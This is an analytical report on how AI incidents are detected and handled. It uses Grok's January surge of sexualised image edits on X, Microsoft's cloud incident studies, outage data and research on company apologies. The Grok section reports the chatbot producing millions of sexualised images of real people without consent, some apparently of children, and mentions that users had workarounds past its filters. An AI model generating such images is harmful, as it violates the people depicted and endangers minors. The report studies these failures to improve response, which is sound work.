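CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. It counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid intended to look sexual. With the help of AI, CCDH classified 12,995 images (65%) as sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*). Scaled up to all 4.6 million, that gives about 3 million sexualised images, including some 23,000 that appear to show children.

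Conger and colleagues used two AI models to analyse 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January. One model detected images containing women, and the other classified those images as sexual or not. The journalists then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million over the nine days, were sexualised images of women. This is compatible with CCDH's higher figure, because CCDH also counted men and children, and the Times meant its estimate to be conservative.

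Random sampling error could shift CCDH's total by only about 30,000 in either direction. It matters more for the estimate of children because that is based on 101 images, which gives a 95% range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes in judging a person's age from an altered picture could add to the uncertainty.

A bigger limitation is that CCDH didn't look at the original photos or the prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out. The bikini picture that Musk shared of himself would count as sexualised under CCDH's definition. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, nevertheless describes all 3 million images as non-consensual. The number of non-consensual images is unknown, but probably very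 large.

CIR collected requests to Grok during one hour on 7 January and analysed 1,625 of them. Of these, 72% were about images of women, and 98% of those were sexualised. Of the requests about images of men, 66% were sexualised, and users often wanted to humiliate the men in other ways, for example with racial caricatures. CIR had searched by keyword, so these percentages don't apply to all requests to Grok. But most of the requests in its sample were blunt orders to strip or alter the person in a photo, which makes consent unlikely.

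More than half of the requests contained similar or repeated wording, and CIR concluded that X could have stopped much of the abuse quickly by blocking key phrases. That seems right as an emergency measure, since even a filter that failed after a few days would have prevented many images at the height of the surge. It does not seem like a lasting solution, because on 9 January CIR needed only 15 minutes to find two workarounds that users already had for making child abuse material.

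#### Before and after the limits

Only one of these groups, the Paris non-profit AI Forensics, compared images from before and after the limits. It sampled 20,000 images that Grok's account generated between 25 December and 1 January. About half showed people in minimal attire, mostly women. By 13–14 January that share had fallen below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026).

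The timing is a little surprising, since X didn't announce its technical limits until late on 14 January. The restriction to paying users can explain a fall in the number of images, but it would reduce the share this much only if subscribers made very different requests from other users. More likely, X had started blocking some requests before the announcement. This would fit Kapoor's report that the European Commission had commented on X's "additional measures" before then.

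These counts cover only the images Grok produced on X. Images made on Grok's website or app can stay private, so outsiders can't count them. AI Forensics found that Grok could make far more explicit images there, including full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January, AI Forensics was still finding images from Grok's image generator of people it suspected were minors. Some users may have moved to the website or app when X became stricter, so the fall to under 10% shows an improvement in Grok's public posts, but not necessarily in how many sexualised images it made overall.

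#### The company's account

On 14 January Musk wrote that he was not aware of any naked images of minors made by Grok. The 101 images CCDH found don't directly contradict this, because CCDH's definition includes swimwear. But Musk referred only to nudity, while X promised in a statement that week to have zero tolerance for "unwanted sexual content" as well as child sexual exploitation.

X had noticed the surge in traffic. Its head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote on 6 January that four days of heavy use had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, but he did not mention the images. A similar surge on the Chevrolet dealership's website had led Fullpath to shut down a chatbot within hours. The surge was a less useful warning at X because the company evidently had a reason to welcome the traffic.

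The company could have paused all editing of photos of people, much as Google had paused Gemini's images of people. In CCDH's sample, 35% of the images were not sexualised. Switching off all image generation for those 11 days would therefore also have blocked about 1.6 million non-sexualised images, most of them presumably harmless. A pause on editing photos of people would have blocked fewer, because users could still have made pictures from scratch. That loss seems small compared with preventing most of the 3 million sexualised images.

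### Images that stayed online

Limiting new images did not remove the old ones. On 15 January, a week after the first restriction, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample (about 29 images) were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. If the sample is representative, about 6,800 such images were still accessible across X.

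CCDH also found that images remained accessible at their direct web addresses after the posts were gone. If a platform stores an image separately from its post, staff have to delete both, or anyone who saved the image's address can keep opening and sharing it.

On 5 January one woman wrote under a sexualised image of herself that she had not given permission and wanted it deleted immediately. People can't report images they don't know about, but xAI could identify everything that Grok's account had posted. It could have hidden every edited photo the account had posted since late December, kept copies as evidence, and restored the harmless ones after checking them. This would have temporarily removed many innocent pictures, but victims would not have had to find each image themselves.

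The problem continued long after January. In June 2026, *X's Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images* (Hutchinson, 2026) described new research showing that users could still make such images. *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, 2026) covered an investigation into explicit material still on Grok's platform. Three months later, *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported a Canadian child protection centre's findings about child abuse material on X, though how much of it came from Grok is unclear. These findings show that safeguards still had gaps, but not how often Grok produced sexualised images, so they can't be compared with the shares AI Forensics measured in January.

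### Ofcom's investigation

Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. Three days later Ofcom (2026) welcomed the new limits but said it still wanted answers about what had gone wrong.

The UK's Online Safety Act covers only part of this incident. According to Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*, the Act treats AI images that users share on a social network like any other user content, but it does not cover some chatbots that interact with only one user. Digital Policy Alert records that Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation. The investigation therefore concerns X and the images on it, not Grok's separate website and app, where AI Forensics had found the most explicit material.

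Ofcom also announced that its researchers would test X and Grok in February and March using their own accounts and devices. These tests should give Ofcom better evidence than screenshots, but X had already changed the system by then, so Ofcom has to rely on records from the company to establish what Grok would have done in early January.

In October Ofcom narrowed its investigation to illegal content, which still includes child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), it had found that accounts without a proven age could see some of the pornography behind X's age checks under certain conditions. X fixed this immediately, and Ofcom said the gap was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had started the investigation. Ofcom then set aside X's duties to protect children from harmful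 content without making any findings on them.

In a separate matter, Ofcom warned X the same day about hateful and terrorist content, as The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports. Ofcom had not issued even provisional findings in the Grok case nine months after opening it. It said it aimed to publish another update before the end of 2026. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order internet providers to block the site.

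In September, Ofcom (2026) also warned other technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

### The EU investigation and the ban on nudification apps

The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The Commission is examining, among other things, whether X assessed Grok's functions before introducing them in the EU and sent the Commission a report (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

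According to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One report called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a closely related system. An assessment before launch would have been a good opportunity for X to consider what people might do with an editor that works on strangers' photos, and to prepare a way to switch it off.

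Vergnolle also cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok posted about 490,000 images a day during the surge. Three people each checking one image per second for eight hours could look at 86,400, less than a fifth of the daily total. A team that small has to depend on automatic filters and on permission to stop the whole function when the filters fail.

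The Commission had not announced a decision by early December 2026. Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law.

On 2 December, the EU's AI Act began to prohibit AI systems that make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. The ban also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material; *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces the wording. Companies that sell or use such systems in the EU face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

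Vergnolle questions whether Europe needs new rules when it could enforce existing ones more vigorously. The ban does add to the existing rules because, as worded, it applies to the AI system whether or not anyone shares the images on a large platform. It should therefore cover Grok's website and app as well as its account on X.

However, the ban covers a narrower range of images than CCDH counted. A bikini doesn't normally expose intimate parts, so many of the January pictures may fall outside the ban even if the person never consented. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, which could clarify the boundary.

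National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban. When the ban took effect, the Commission also asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps from spreading, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Many people find these tools through app stores and search engines, so acting against those services could reduce use even when a developer is hard to reach.

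The ban had little immediate effect on the most popular nudification websites. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the top ten were still accessible in the EU on the afternoon of 2 December. Together, the ten had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over six million from the EU. The only one that seemed to have gone offline was subject to Estonian law.

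## Microsoft's cloud incident records and what goes with faster recovery

The failures of Grok, Tay and Bing Chat were public, but the companies chose which dates and causes to disclose. Internal incident records are a better guide to the factors associated with quick recovery because they also cover failures that never made the news. Microsoft's engineers keep such records for its cloud services, some of which supply OpenAI's models to other companies. Most of the recorded incidents are outages, failed deployments and slow replies, so they offer only indirect evidence about harmful outputs.

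### How the study compared AI services with others

In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined Microsoft's cloud incidents from June 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, to February 2024. They classed an incident as generative AI if it belonged to a service such as Azure OpenAI, or if its title contained a word such as "GPT" or "LLM". They found hundreds of thousands of these incidents and collected the same number from Microsoft's other cloud services over the same period. They left out incidents that were still active, which may have included some of the longest.

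The researchers used these large sets to compare how Microsoft found incidents and how long the incidents lasted. They studied symptoms, causes and fixes by reading a much smaller set of high-severity incidents that had a detailed analysis of the cause. Two researchers developed categories on 40% of this smaller set, refined them on another 20%, and independently labelled the remaining 40%. Their agreement was between 0.89 and 0.93, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These scores may slightly overstate how consistent the labelling was, because the researchers went through several rounds and reported the one with the highest agreement.

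Because Microsoft's policy was to hide absolute numbers, the paper gives times in arbitrary units, and a unit could be an hour or a day. It also omits the number of high-severity incidents, so a share of 3.8% could be four incidents or four hundred.

| Measure | Generative AI services | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people found | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents that monitors found | 11.0% | 3.8% |
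| False alarms among incidents that people found | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 monitor-found incidents | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Mean time to mitigate | 1.12 units | 0.65 units |

Generative AI incidents took 1.7 times as long to mitigate on average, though the paper also gives the ratio as 1.83 without explaining the difference. Customers may not have discovered all of the 38.3% attributed to people, because that category includes Microsoft's own engineers.

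Chen and colleagues found that AI incidents took longer at every severity level and for every type of fix, with or without a runbook, and whether a person or a monitor had found them. The difference therefore isn't due only to AI services having fewer monitors.

However, 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or in preview. A new service is likely to have fewer runbooks, less suitable monitors and staff who haven't seen its faults, and any of these could slow recovery. The two groups of incidents may also come from different years. The number of AI incidents rose nearly tenfold after GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, so most of them probably date from the last year of the study, while incidents in older services may have been spread more evenly.

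Low-severity incidents make up most of the records and took the longest, because engineers often left them open. The means of 1.12 and 0.65 therefore also partly reflect how long minor problems waited. Medians for urgent incidents would be more useful to a company that needs to stop a chatbot from abusing people.

### Detection, first assignment and runbooks

Chen and colleagues reproduce an alert that shows how a good monitor can save time. The monitor raised an incident when more than 4% of a service's calls had failed over the previous hour. The ticket named the service, listed the errors by type and linked to the runbook. One of the errors was that an application's secret keys had expired, so the engineer could see the likely cause without searching logs.

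Such tickets are also easier to send to the right team. Staff reassigned 9.3% of the AI incidents that monitors had found, compared with 14.3% of those that people had found. Gaikwad (2026), in *Terminology for Reporting Output Behavior Incidents in Large Language Model Services*, points out that each handover adds delay, and that staff can't apply a fix until the incident reaches someone able to act. (Gaikwad's document is one author's draft for an internet standards body, not an agreed standard.)

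Reassignment probably explains very little of the gap between AI and other services, though. If both had reassignment rates of 14.3% for incidents that people find and 9.3% for the rest, reducing the share that people find from 38.3% to 13.7% would prevent only about 1.2 reassignments per 100 incidents. To account for the whole difference of 0.47 units, each reassignment would have to add 38 units, more than 30 times the length of an average incident.

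Runbooks could save more time, especially when the person on call didn't build the system. In Microsoft's records, incidents with a runbook ended sooner than those without one, and incidents detected by monitors ended sooner than those reported by people. Chen and colleagues chart both results in normalised times and don't state how much sooner the typical incident ended.

### Why the records don't prove that runbooks work

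Engineers tend to write runbooks for problems they have seen before, which are easier to fix anyway. Suppose a company has 60 routine incidents that take one hour each and 40 unfamiliar ones that take ten hours each. It has runbooks for 50 of the routine incidents and five of the unfamiliar ones. Even if the runbooks didn't help at all, incidents with a runbook would last 1.8 hours on average, compared with 8 hours for those without.

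Monitors raise the same difficulty, since engineers set them up to catch known faults. They can also catch brief faults that end before any customer complains. In Chen and colleagues' high-severity set, 19.7% of incidents ended without anyone fixing them. If monitors find more of these, the incidents they find will be shorter even if early warning does not speed recovery.

Another Microsoft study suggests that this does happen. In *An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems*, Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues analysed all 156 high-severity incidents on a platform for running AI models between April and June 2025. Monitors found 115 of them (74%) before a customer reported them. Staff watched but took no other action in 61 of those 115 incidents (53%), compared with 14 of the other 41 (34%). They needed a hotfix (a quick change to code or settings) for 25% of the incidents that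 monitors found and 37% of the rest. The incidents that monitors found therefore seem to have been easier on average, although some of the difference could be chance because the other group had only 41 incidents.

This study reports mitigation times in actual hours from the start of the fault. The median was 8 hours in April, 7 in May and 6 in June, but a quarter of incidents took more than 32 hours in April, 49 in May and 12 in June. The paper's introduction describes times "up to 49 hours", which understates them, because a quarter of May's incidents took longer.

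Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) cover the same incidents in an earlier paper, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, so the two papers are not independent evidence. They attribute the long recovery times partly to hotfixes, which engineers have to validate before release, and describe restarting machines and redirecting traffic to healthy ones as faster. That is plausible, but they publish recovery times by month and not by type of fix, so readers can't check how much faster these measures were.

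### How Microsoft's engineers ended incidents

Chen and colleagues sorted the fixes for high-severity AI incidents into seven categories:

| How the incident ended | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Improvised fix | 22.4% | Blocking a malicious user |
| Recovery without a fix | 19.7% | Automatic retries succeed |
| Rollback | 15.2% | Returning to an earlier build or earlier settings |
| Change of settings | 13.0% | Switching off a faulty feature |
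| Infrastructure fix | 12.1% | Adding computing capacity |
| Action by a customer or partner | 10.0% | Rewriting a prompt that produces unexpected content |
| Code fix | 7.6% | Adding a way to handle errors |

Bugs in code caused 21.5% of these incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6% of all the incidents with a code fix. They often restored the service some other way and could repair the code later. A rollback needs only an earlier version that works, whereas new code has to be designed, tested and released. OpenAI likewise withdrew its GPT-4o update before retraining anything. The percentages don't show how much time each choice saved.

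Improvised fixes ended 54.7% of incidents in Microsoft's other services, more than twice the share in its AI services. Chen and colleagues conclude that AI incidents more often need elaborate work, such as changes to settings or infrastructure. The difference may partly reflect how new the AI services were, since staff are better at improvising on systems they know well.

Customers or partners fixed 10% of the incidents, which matters to deployers because they may have to make the fix themselves. Microsoft's engineers sometimes advised a customer to rewrite a prompt or switch to a more stable model. A deployer whose only chatbot expert is on holiday could get the right advice within minutes and still take days to act on it.

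### How much of this applies to harmful outputs

Bad output was the main symptom in only 14.5% of the high-severity incidents, with low-quality or invalid replies in 10.7% and a malfunctioning content filter in 3.8%. Even the 3.8% includes filters that blocked harmless requests, so the share with hateful, sexual or dangerous content must be lower than 14.5% and may be much lower. Only about five of the 156 incidents in the 2025 sample involved invalid output, which Ranganathan and colleagues trace to faults such as encoding errors. These faults produce garbled text rather than abusive content.

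The monitors that worked well for outages would miss most harmful outputs. An alarm that counts failed calls doesn't react to a hateful reply, because the call succeeded. Chen and colleagues note that users often discover invalid outputs, and list three ways to detect them automatically: asking the model to judge its own reply, training another model on human-labelled examples, and checking whether repeated answers agree. They consider none of these both affordable and fully effective. Checking for agreement would also miss a chatbot that is consistently offensive.

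Automatic detection can also be slow when harmful replies are rare. Gaikwad observes that detection time depends on how many replies a monitor checks. Suppose the invented retailer has a perfect classifier but can check only 1% of its chatbot's 10,000 replies an hour. If 0.2% of replies are harmful, the classifier would find one every five hours on average, while the customers in the earlier example complained after three hours.

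Which team is assigned an incident first may matter more for harmful outputs than it did in Microsoft's records. An alert about failed calls usually shows which service is at fault, but a screenshot of an abusive reply doesn't show whether the prompt, the filter, the search results or the model caused it. If the deployer rents its chatbot, the supplier may have to fix the fault. A runbook can name one person who has permission to switch the chatbot off while others look for the cause.

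Fixes for harmful outputs are also harder to check than fixes for outages. A company might therefore contain both kinds of incident equally fast but take much longer to restore normal service after harmful outputs.

### Public outages at OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI

Recovery times are also available for outages at companies that run public chatbots. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services for Large Language Models*, collected about 540 incident reports from the status pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI, up to August 2024. The median time to resolve an incident ranged from 0.77 hours for Anthropic's API to 1.32 hours for ChatGPT. Between 6% and 8% of incidents at each company lasted more than a day.

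These times start when the company announces that it is investigating, so they exclude the earlier delay. In a major ChatGPT outage on 10 April 2024, users' reports began to rise at about 17:30, and OpenAI started investigating at 17:56. OpenAI took 2.7 hours to identify the cause, ten minutes to apply a fix and seven more to confirm that the problem was over.

In all eight services in the study, checking that a fix worked took the largest share of resolution time, from 44% to 83%. Faster repairs would therefore have shortened many incidents only a little. For harmful outputs, which take more effort to check, the share could be higher.

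More recent figures are patchy. An OpenAI outage in September 2026 lasted just under two hours, according to Notebookcheck. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that days of major disruption across four AI apps rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 a year later, 39 of them for Claude. More outages mean more work for people on call, but the count doesn't show whether recovery slowed.

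Chu and colleagues had no information about the companies' response teams, so their results can't explain why Anthropic resolved incidents faster than OpenAI. Only 6% of the reports included a postmortem. Gaikwad warns against comparing such times between companies, partly because incidents that never reach staff aren't counted. A company could appear to recover faster just because it overlooks the incidents that take longest to notice.

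### Response teams and rehearsals in security research

The best available numbers on response teams concern data breaches. They come from an annual study conducted by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, and sponsored and analysed by IBM. The 2023 edition covered 553 organisations that had breaches between March 2022 and March 2023, according to IBM's *Half of Breached Organizations Unwilling to Increase Security Spend* (2023).

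That edition measured the value of teams and planning mostly in money. IBM found that breaches cost an average of $3.62 million at organisations with high levels of response planning and testing, and $5.11 million at those with little or none. Organisations with a response team had costs about $222,000 below the overall average of $4.45 million. Smartlockr, a security vendor, cites a figure from the 2023 study that organisations with both a team and a tested plan found breaches 54 days sooner. The figure combines the two, so it can't show how much the team contributed.

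IBM's figures on playbooks and internal detection are more directly relevant. Organisations with automated playbooks for ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files) contained such attacks in 68 days on average, compared with 80 days for those without. Breaches took 59 days to contain after discovery when an organisation's own security staff or tools found them, and 70 days when a friendly outsider did. Both results are consistent with Microsoft's records.

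Later editions contain less about response teams. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), which covers 600 organisations, no longer lists response teams or plan testing among its 30 cost factors. It reports that organisations with extensive security AI and automation took 204 days to find and contain a breach, compared with 284 days for those with none. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations, according to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026). In that edition, internal teams found and contained breaches about 15% faster than external providers, according to Underhill's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

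These comparisons don't show that the teams or tools caused the improvement. An organisation that rehearses its response probably also has more money, better-trained staff and newer systems. IBM looks at each cost factor on its own, so its figures can't separate the effects of these advantages. Organisations may also call in external providers for the most difficult breaches, which would make internal teams look faster than they are. IBM also sells security products and services, so it has an interest in the results.

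Data breaches also unfold much more slowly than most chatbot incidents. The 2026 average was 247 days, with 183 to find the breach and 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Intruders try to stay hidden, whereas anyone could see Grok's posts. But a believable error like Air Canada's false refund rule can also go unnoticed for months, so the security figures may be a better guide to that sort of incident than to a sudden burst of abuse.

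The evidence on rehearsals alone is weaker still. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) recommends tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined incident, but gives no measurement of their effect. Baker Donelson is a law firm that runs such exercises for clients. IBM's 2023 figures combine having a plan with testing it, so they don't show how much testing adds.

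Neither the security reports nor the cloud studies compare on-call rules. Chu and colleagues found that incidents peaked between 8 am and 4 pm Pacific time, when many of the companies' staff would have been at work anyway. Microsoft labelled 27 of the 156 incidents from 2025 as resolved by staff during business hours. Neither paper on the 2025 incidents compares these 27 with the other 129, which might have given a first idea of what out-of-hours cover achieves.

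### What a convincing test would need

No published study seems to isolate the effect of a dedicated response team on harmful-output incidents. A large company could measure it by giving teams to randomly chosen services first and comparing their recovery times with those of services still without one. Random choice would stop the company from assigning teams only to its best-run services.

Such a test would be slow because recovery times vary so much. Suppose a dedicated team halves the typical recovery time. If times varied as little as Microsoft's did in June 2025, the company would need about 35 incidents with a team and 35 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If they varied as much as in April, it would need nearly 140 of each. Both estimates assume that the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. Microsoft's platform had about five invalid-output incidents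 in three months, so at that rate the test would take 3.5 to 14 years.

Drills would be quicker. A company could plant harmful replies in a copy of its chatbot, give half of its on-call staff a runbook and time how long each person takes to stop the replies. This could show within weeks whether the runbook helps, though it wouldn't reproduce the pressure of a real incident or the delay before anyone notices it.

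## What companies are publicly reported to do after AI incidents

News reports cover far more companies than Microsoft's records of its own engineers' work, but they show only the part of each response that became public. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used such reports to count the responses to 9,705 recorded AI incidents. The incidents involve AI of every kind, from facial recognition to driverless cars, so the results aren't specific to harmful chatbot outputs. The counts also include responses by courts, regulators and others as well as companies.

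### How the study turned news into counts

The entries came from three public collections of reported incidents: 1,200 from the AI Incident Database, 1,478 from the AIAAIC Repository, and 7,027 from the AI Incidents Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. These databases define an incident differently, and the researchers did not remove duplicates when the same event appeared in more than one. They also had to label the responses themselves. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, but these classify causes and harms rather than responses, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that none covers all the database's entries.

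A single article, usually the first one the database had linked, represented each entry. This stops a famous incident from being counted many times within a database, but the first article can't cover repairs the company made after publication.

A language model, GPT-5-mini, read each article and listed the actions taken after the incident. It found none in 2,803 entries, either because the article reported no response or because it didn't describe an AI incident. These made up 5% of the AI Incident Database's entries and 35% of the OECD's. A formatting error lost nine more, leaving 6,893 entries. The model then gave each one up to five labels from a list of 32 types of response.

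The list, called the AI Risk Response Taxonomy, extends an earlier MIT list that grouped 831 measures from 13 published frameworks into 23 types. Popchanovska and colleagues added nine types that the MIT list had left out or had not separated from other measures, including lawsuits, compensation and denial. At least one of the nine appears in 77–81% of the classified entries, so a company that plans only for the measures in the frameworks will be unprepared for much of what may follow an incident.

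To check the model's labels, two people labeled 300 entries without seeing the model's choices or each other's. The researchers measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels two raters share by the number of different labels either used. If one rater picks investigation, restriction and lawsuit, and the other picks investigation, restriction and compensation, they share two of four labels and score 0.5. The two people scored 0.66 with each other, while the model scored 0.76 with one of them and 0.81 with the other. After correction for chance, these scores were 0.76, 0.84 and 0.88 respectively, where 1 is perfect agreement.

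These scores show that people and the model applied the labels similarly, but not that the labels are right. Both were given the names of the 32 types without definitions, and the people worked from the model's list of actions, not the articles. If the model had listed an action wrongly, everyone could agree on the wrong label.

Another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, checked the lists of actions for 100 random entries. It rated 325 of 375 statements (86.7%) as faithful to the article. Most of the others omitted a hedge or an attribution, so a company's claim that it had removed a feature could be listed as fact.

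### What the articles report

The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest figure across the three databases and are not margins of error. An entry can appear in several rows.

| Reported response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Court, police or regulatory action | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Restriction or withdrawal of the system or its use | 19.5–25.2% |
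| Compensation, or a market restriction such as removal from an app store | 12.6–15.8% |
| Training or support for staff, users or victims | 10.8–16.5% |
| Explicit denial or avoidance | 3.3–4.4% |

These percentages exclude entries in which the model found no response. Including them lowers the share of entries with an investigation from 30.1% to 19.5% in the OECD's database and from 42.8% to 40.2% in the AI Incident Database.

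Some of the categories are broader than their names suggest. A lawsuit counts as court action as soon as someone files it, and an investigation counts as soon as a company announces it. OpenAI's plan to have ChatGPT remind users to take breaks was labeled a restriction.

Individual labels can also be wrong. An entry about ChatGPT falsely accusing a Norwegian man of killing two of his sons has a restriction label, apparently because the article mentions that Apple suspended an unrelated news summary tool. Neither entry about the news site CNET has that label, although its owner paused the site's AI-written articles after errors. Another entry is labeled a denial because an executive answered a protester with "I heard your protest, thank you." Such mistakes matter less in a total of thousands than in any single case, but they make small categories such as denial less reliable.

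### Why lawsuits are easier to see than repairs

Court filings and regulators' orders are often public, and journalists look for them. An engineer who corrects a system prompt on a Tuesday afternoon doesn't normally issue a press release. Suppose that after 1,000 incidents, companies quietly repair the system in 600 cases and face a lawsuit in 100. If the press reports 5% of the repairs and 90% of the lawsuits, readers will see 30 repairs and 90 lawsuits. Lawsuits will look three times as common as repairs, although they were only a sixth as common. (These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real reporting rates.)

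Some incidents reach the news only because of a legal case, as seems to have happened with Air Canada's false refund rule. This further exaggerates the share of lawsuits, because the database never records similar errors that customers accepted or failed to notice.

Silence is even harder to count, because a company that ignores a complaint rarely gives journalists anything to report unless they already have the story and are asking for comment. Popchanovska and colleagues also intended a company's defence in court to count as litigation, not denial. The figure of 3.3–4.4% is therefore probably too low, and it doesn't show that more than 95% of companies accept responsibility.

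The study also doesn't measure how fast or how well anyone responded. A feature restriction gets the same label whether it took an hour or a year, and whether it stopped every harmful output or left several workarounds, as X's first limits on Grok's images did. Popchanovska and colleagues suggest that later research link the labels to recovery time and to whether similar incidents recur. A simple comparison could still mislead, as it could with runbooks, because companies probably restrict systems more often after serious incidents.

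### Deny, diminish or rebuild

Researchers who study public statements after a crisis often use situational crisis communication theory, developed by the communication scholar Timothy Coombs. It sorts statements into three groups. Companies can deny by rejecting the accusation, attacking the accuser or blaming someone else. They can diminish by offering excuses or arguing that the harm was small. They can rebuild by apologising or paying compensation. According to the theory, a company should do more to make amends when the public holds it more responsible.

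Real companies mix these, as Microsoft did when it both blamed users for Tay's tweets and apologised.

Popchanovska and colleagues argue that denial can prolong harm as well as annoy people. They combine Coombs's theory with STAMP, a safety engineering model that treats accidents as failures of control. Regulators set limits for companies, and companies set limits for their systems, but both need accurate information about faults. A company that denies a fault withholds that information, so regulators, courts and users act later than they could have. Denial can also delay the company's own response, as it probably did for a few hours with Tessa.

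This is a reasonable argument, but the study doesn't measure any delay, and one of its examples shows that denial and correction can go together. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT after a data breach and gave OpenAI 20 days to report what it had done. OpenAI blocked access in Italy, fixed several of the violations and resumed the service that spring, although it said it believed it complied with the law. A company can dispute its legal liability in public while its engineers fix the fault, and sometimes its denial is true.

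### What apologies and explanations do for trust

Experiments allow a fairer comparison of company statements than news reports do, because researchers randomly assign which statement each person sees. In *The Role of Ethics of Care Messaging in AI Crisis Communication*, Choi (2024) gave 532 people a story about an AI crisis at an invented company, which then denied the problem, made an excuse or apologised. Apology improved the company's reputation more than denial or excuses did, although many of the direct effects were not statistically significant. PR Daily's *The best way to respond to an AI crisis* describes an earlier experiment by Choi, about a recruiting tool biased towards men, in which denial did worst and apology and excuse did not differ significantly.

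A company that blames its customers for a chatbot failure can protect its reputation somewhat by expressing empathy. Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2025), in *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures*, showed 586 Americans a news story about an invented airline's faulty chatbot. Different versions of the story blamed the airline, the chatbot, its developer or the customers. The airline then blamed its customers, with or without an expression of empathy. When the story had blamed anyone other than the customers, the airline's reputation averaged 3.46 on a seven-point scale without empathy and 4.29 with it. When the story had also blamed the customers, the averages were 3.96 and 4.28.

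Jimenez Barreto and colleagues conclude that a warm denial can significantly reduce reputational damage. Their results show that it works better than a cold denial. No participants saw the airline apologize or say nothing, so the study doesn't show whether a warm denial works better than admitting the fault.

Other experiments test what the chatbot itself should write after a mistake. In *Can “AI” Repair Trust?* (Konopka and Wiesche, 2025), 357 people used a simulated shop's chatbot that misunderstood them or failed to understand them at all. Trust was higher when the chatbot apologised or gave an explanation than when it did not try to repair trust. Asking the customer questions did not help significantly. TU Dortmund reports that in a later experiment with 261 people, apologies and explanations again restored trust about equally, but people who got explanations were more likely to keep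 using the chatbot. That result favours explanations, because behaviour is better evidence than questionnaire answers.

The best wording also depends on the chatbot and the mistake. In *The Effects of Chatbot Recovery Strategies and Anthropomorphic Image Type*, Wang, Xu and Wu (2026) had 162 Chinese students read about a chatbot that failed to book a flight and succeeded on the second attempt. After the failure, it offered either an apology with sympathy or possible causes and solutions. When the chatbot had a smiling, casually dressed avatar, satisfaction averaged 6.10 out of 7 with sympathy and 4.86 with information. When the avatar was formally dressed, satisfaction averaged 4.37 with sympathy and 6.48 with information. The informative chatbot also displayed the full flight details at the end, which may explain part of the gap with the formally dressed avatar.

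The University of South Florida's *When an empathetic chatbot can make things worse* (2026) describes three experiments in which a chatbot's sympathy sometimes worsened customers' reactions, apparently because it felt intrusive.

Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, asked 162 people to choose between pairs of chatbot apologies. Participants generally preferred an explanation to a bare "I'm sorry" or an expression of sympathy. However, they preferred sympathy after a sexist career suggestion and had no clear preference after an invented citation. They were more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after an ordinary factual error than after a biased or invented answer. This suggests that some harmful outputs will reduce trust more than a wrong booking time would, whatever the chatbot writes afterwards.

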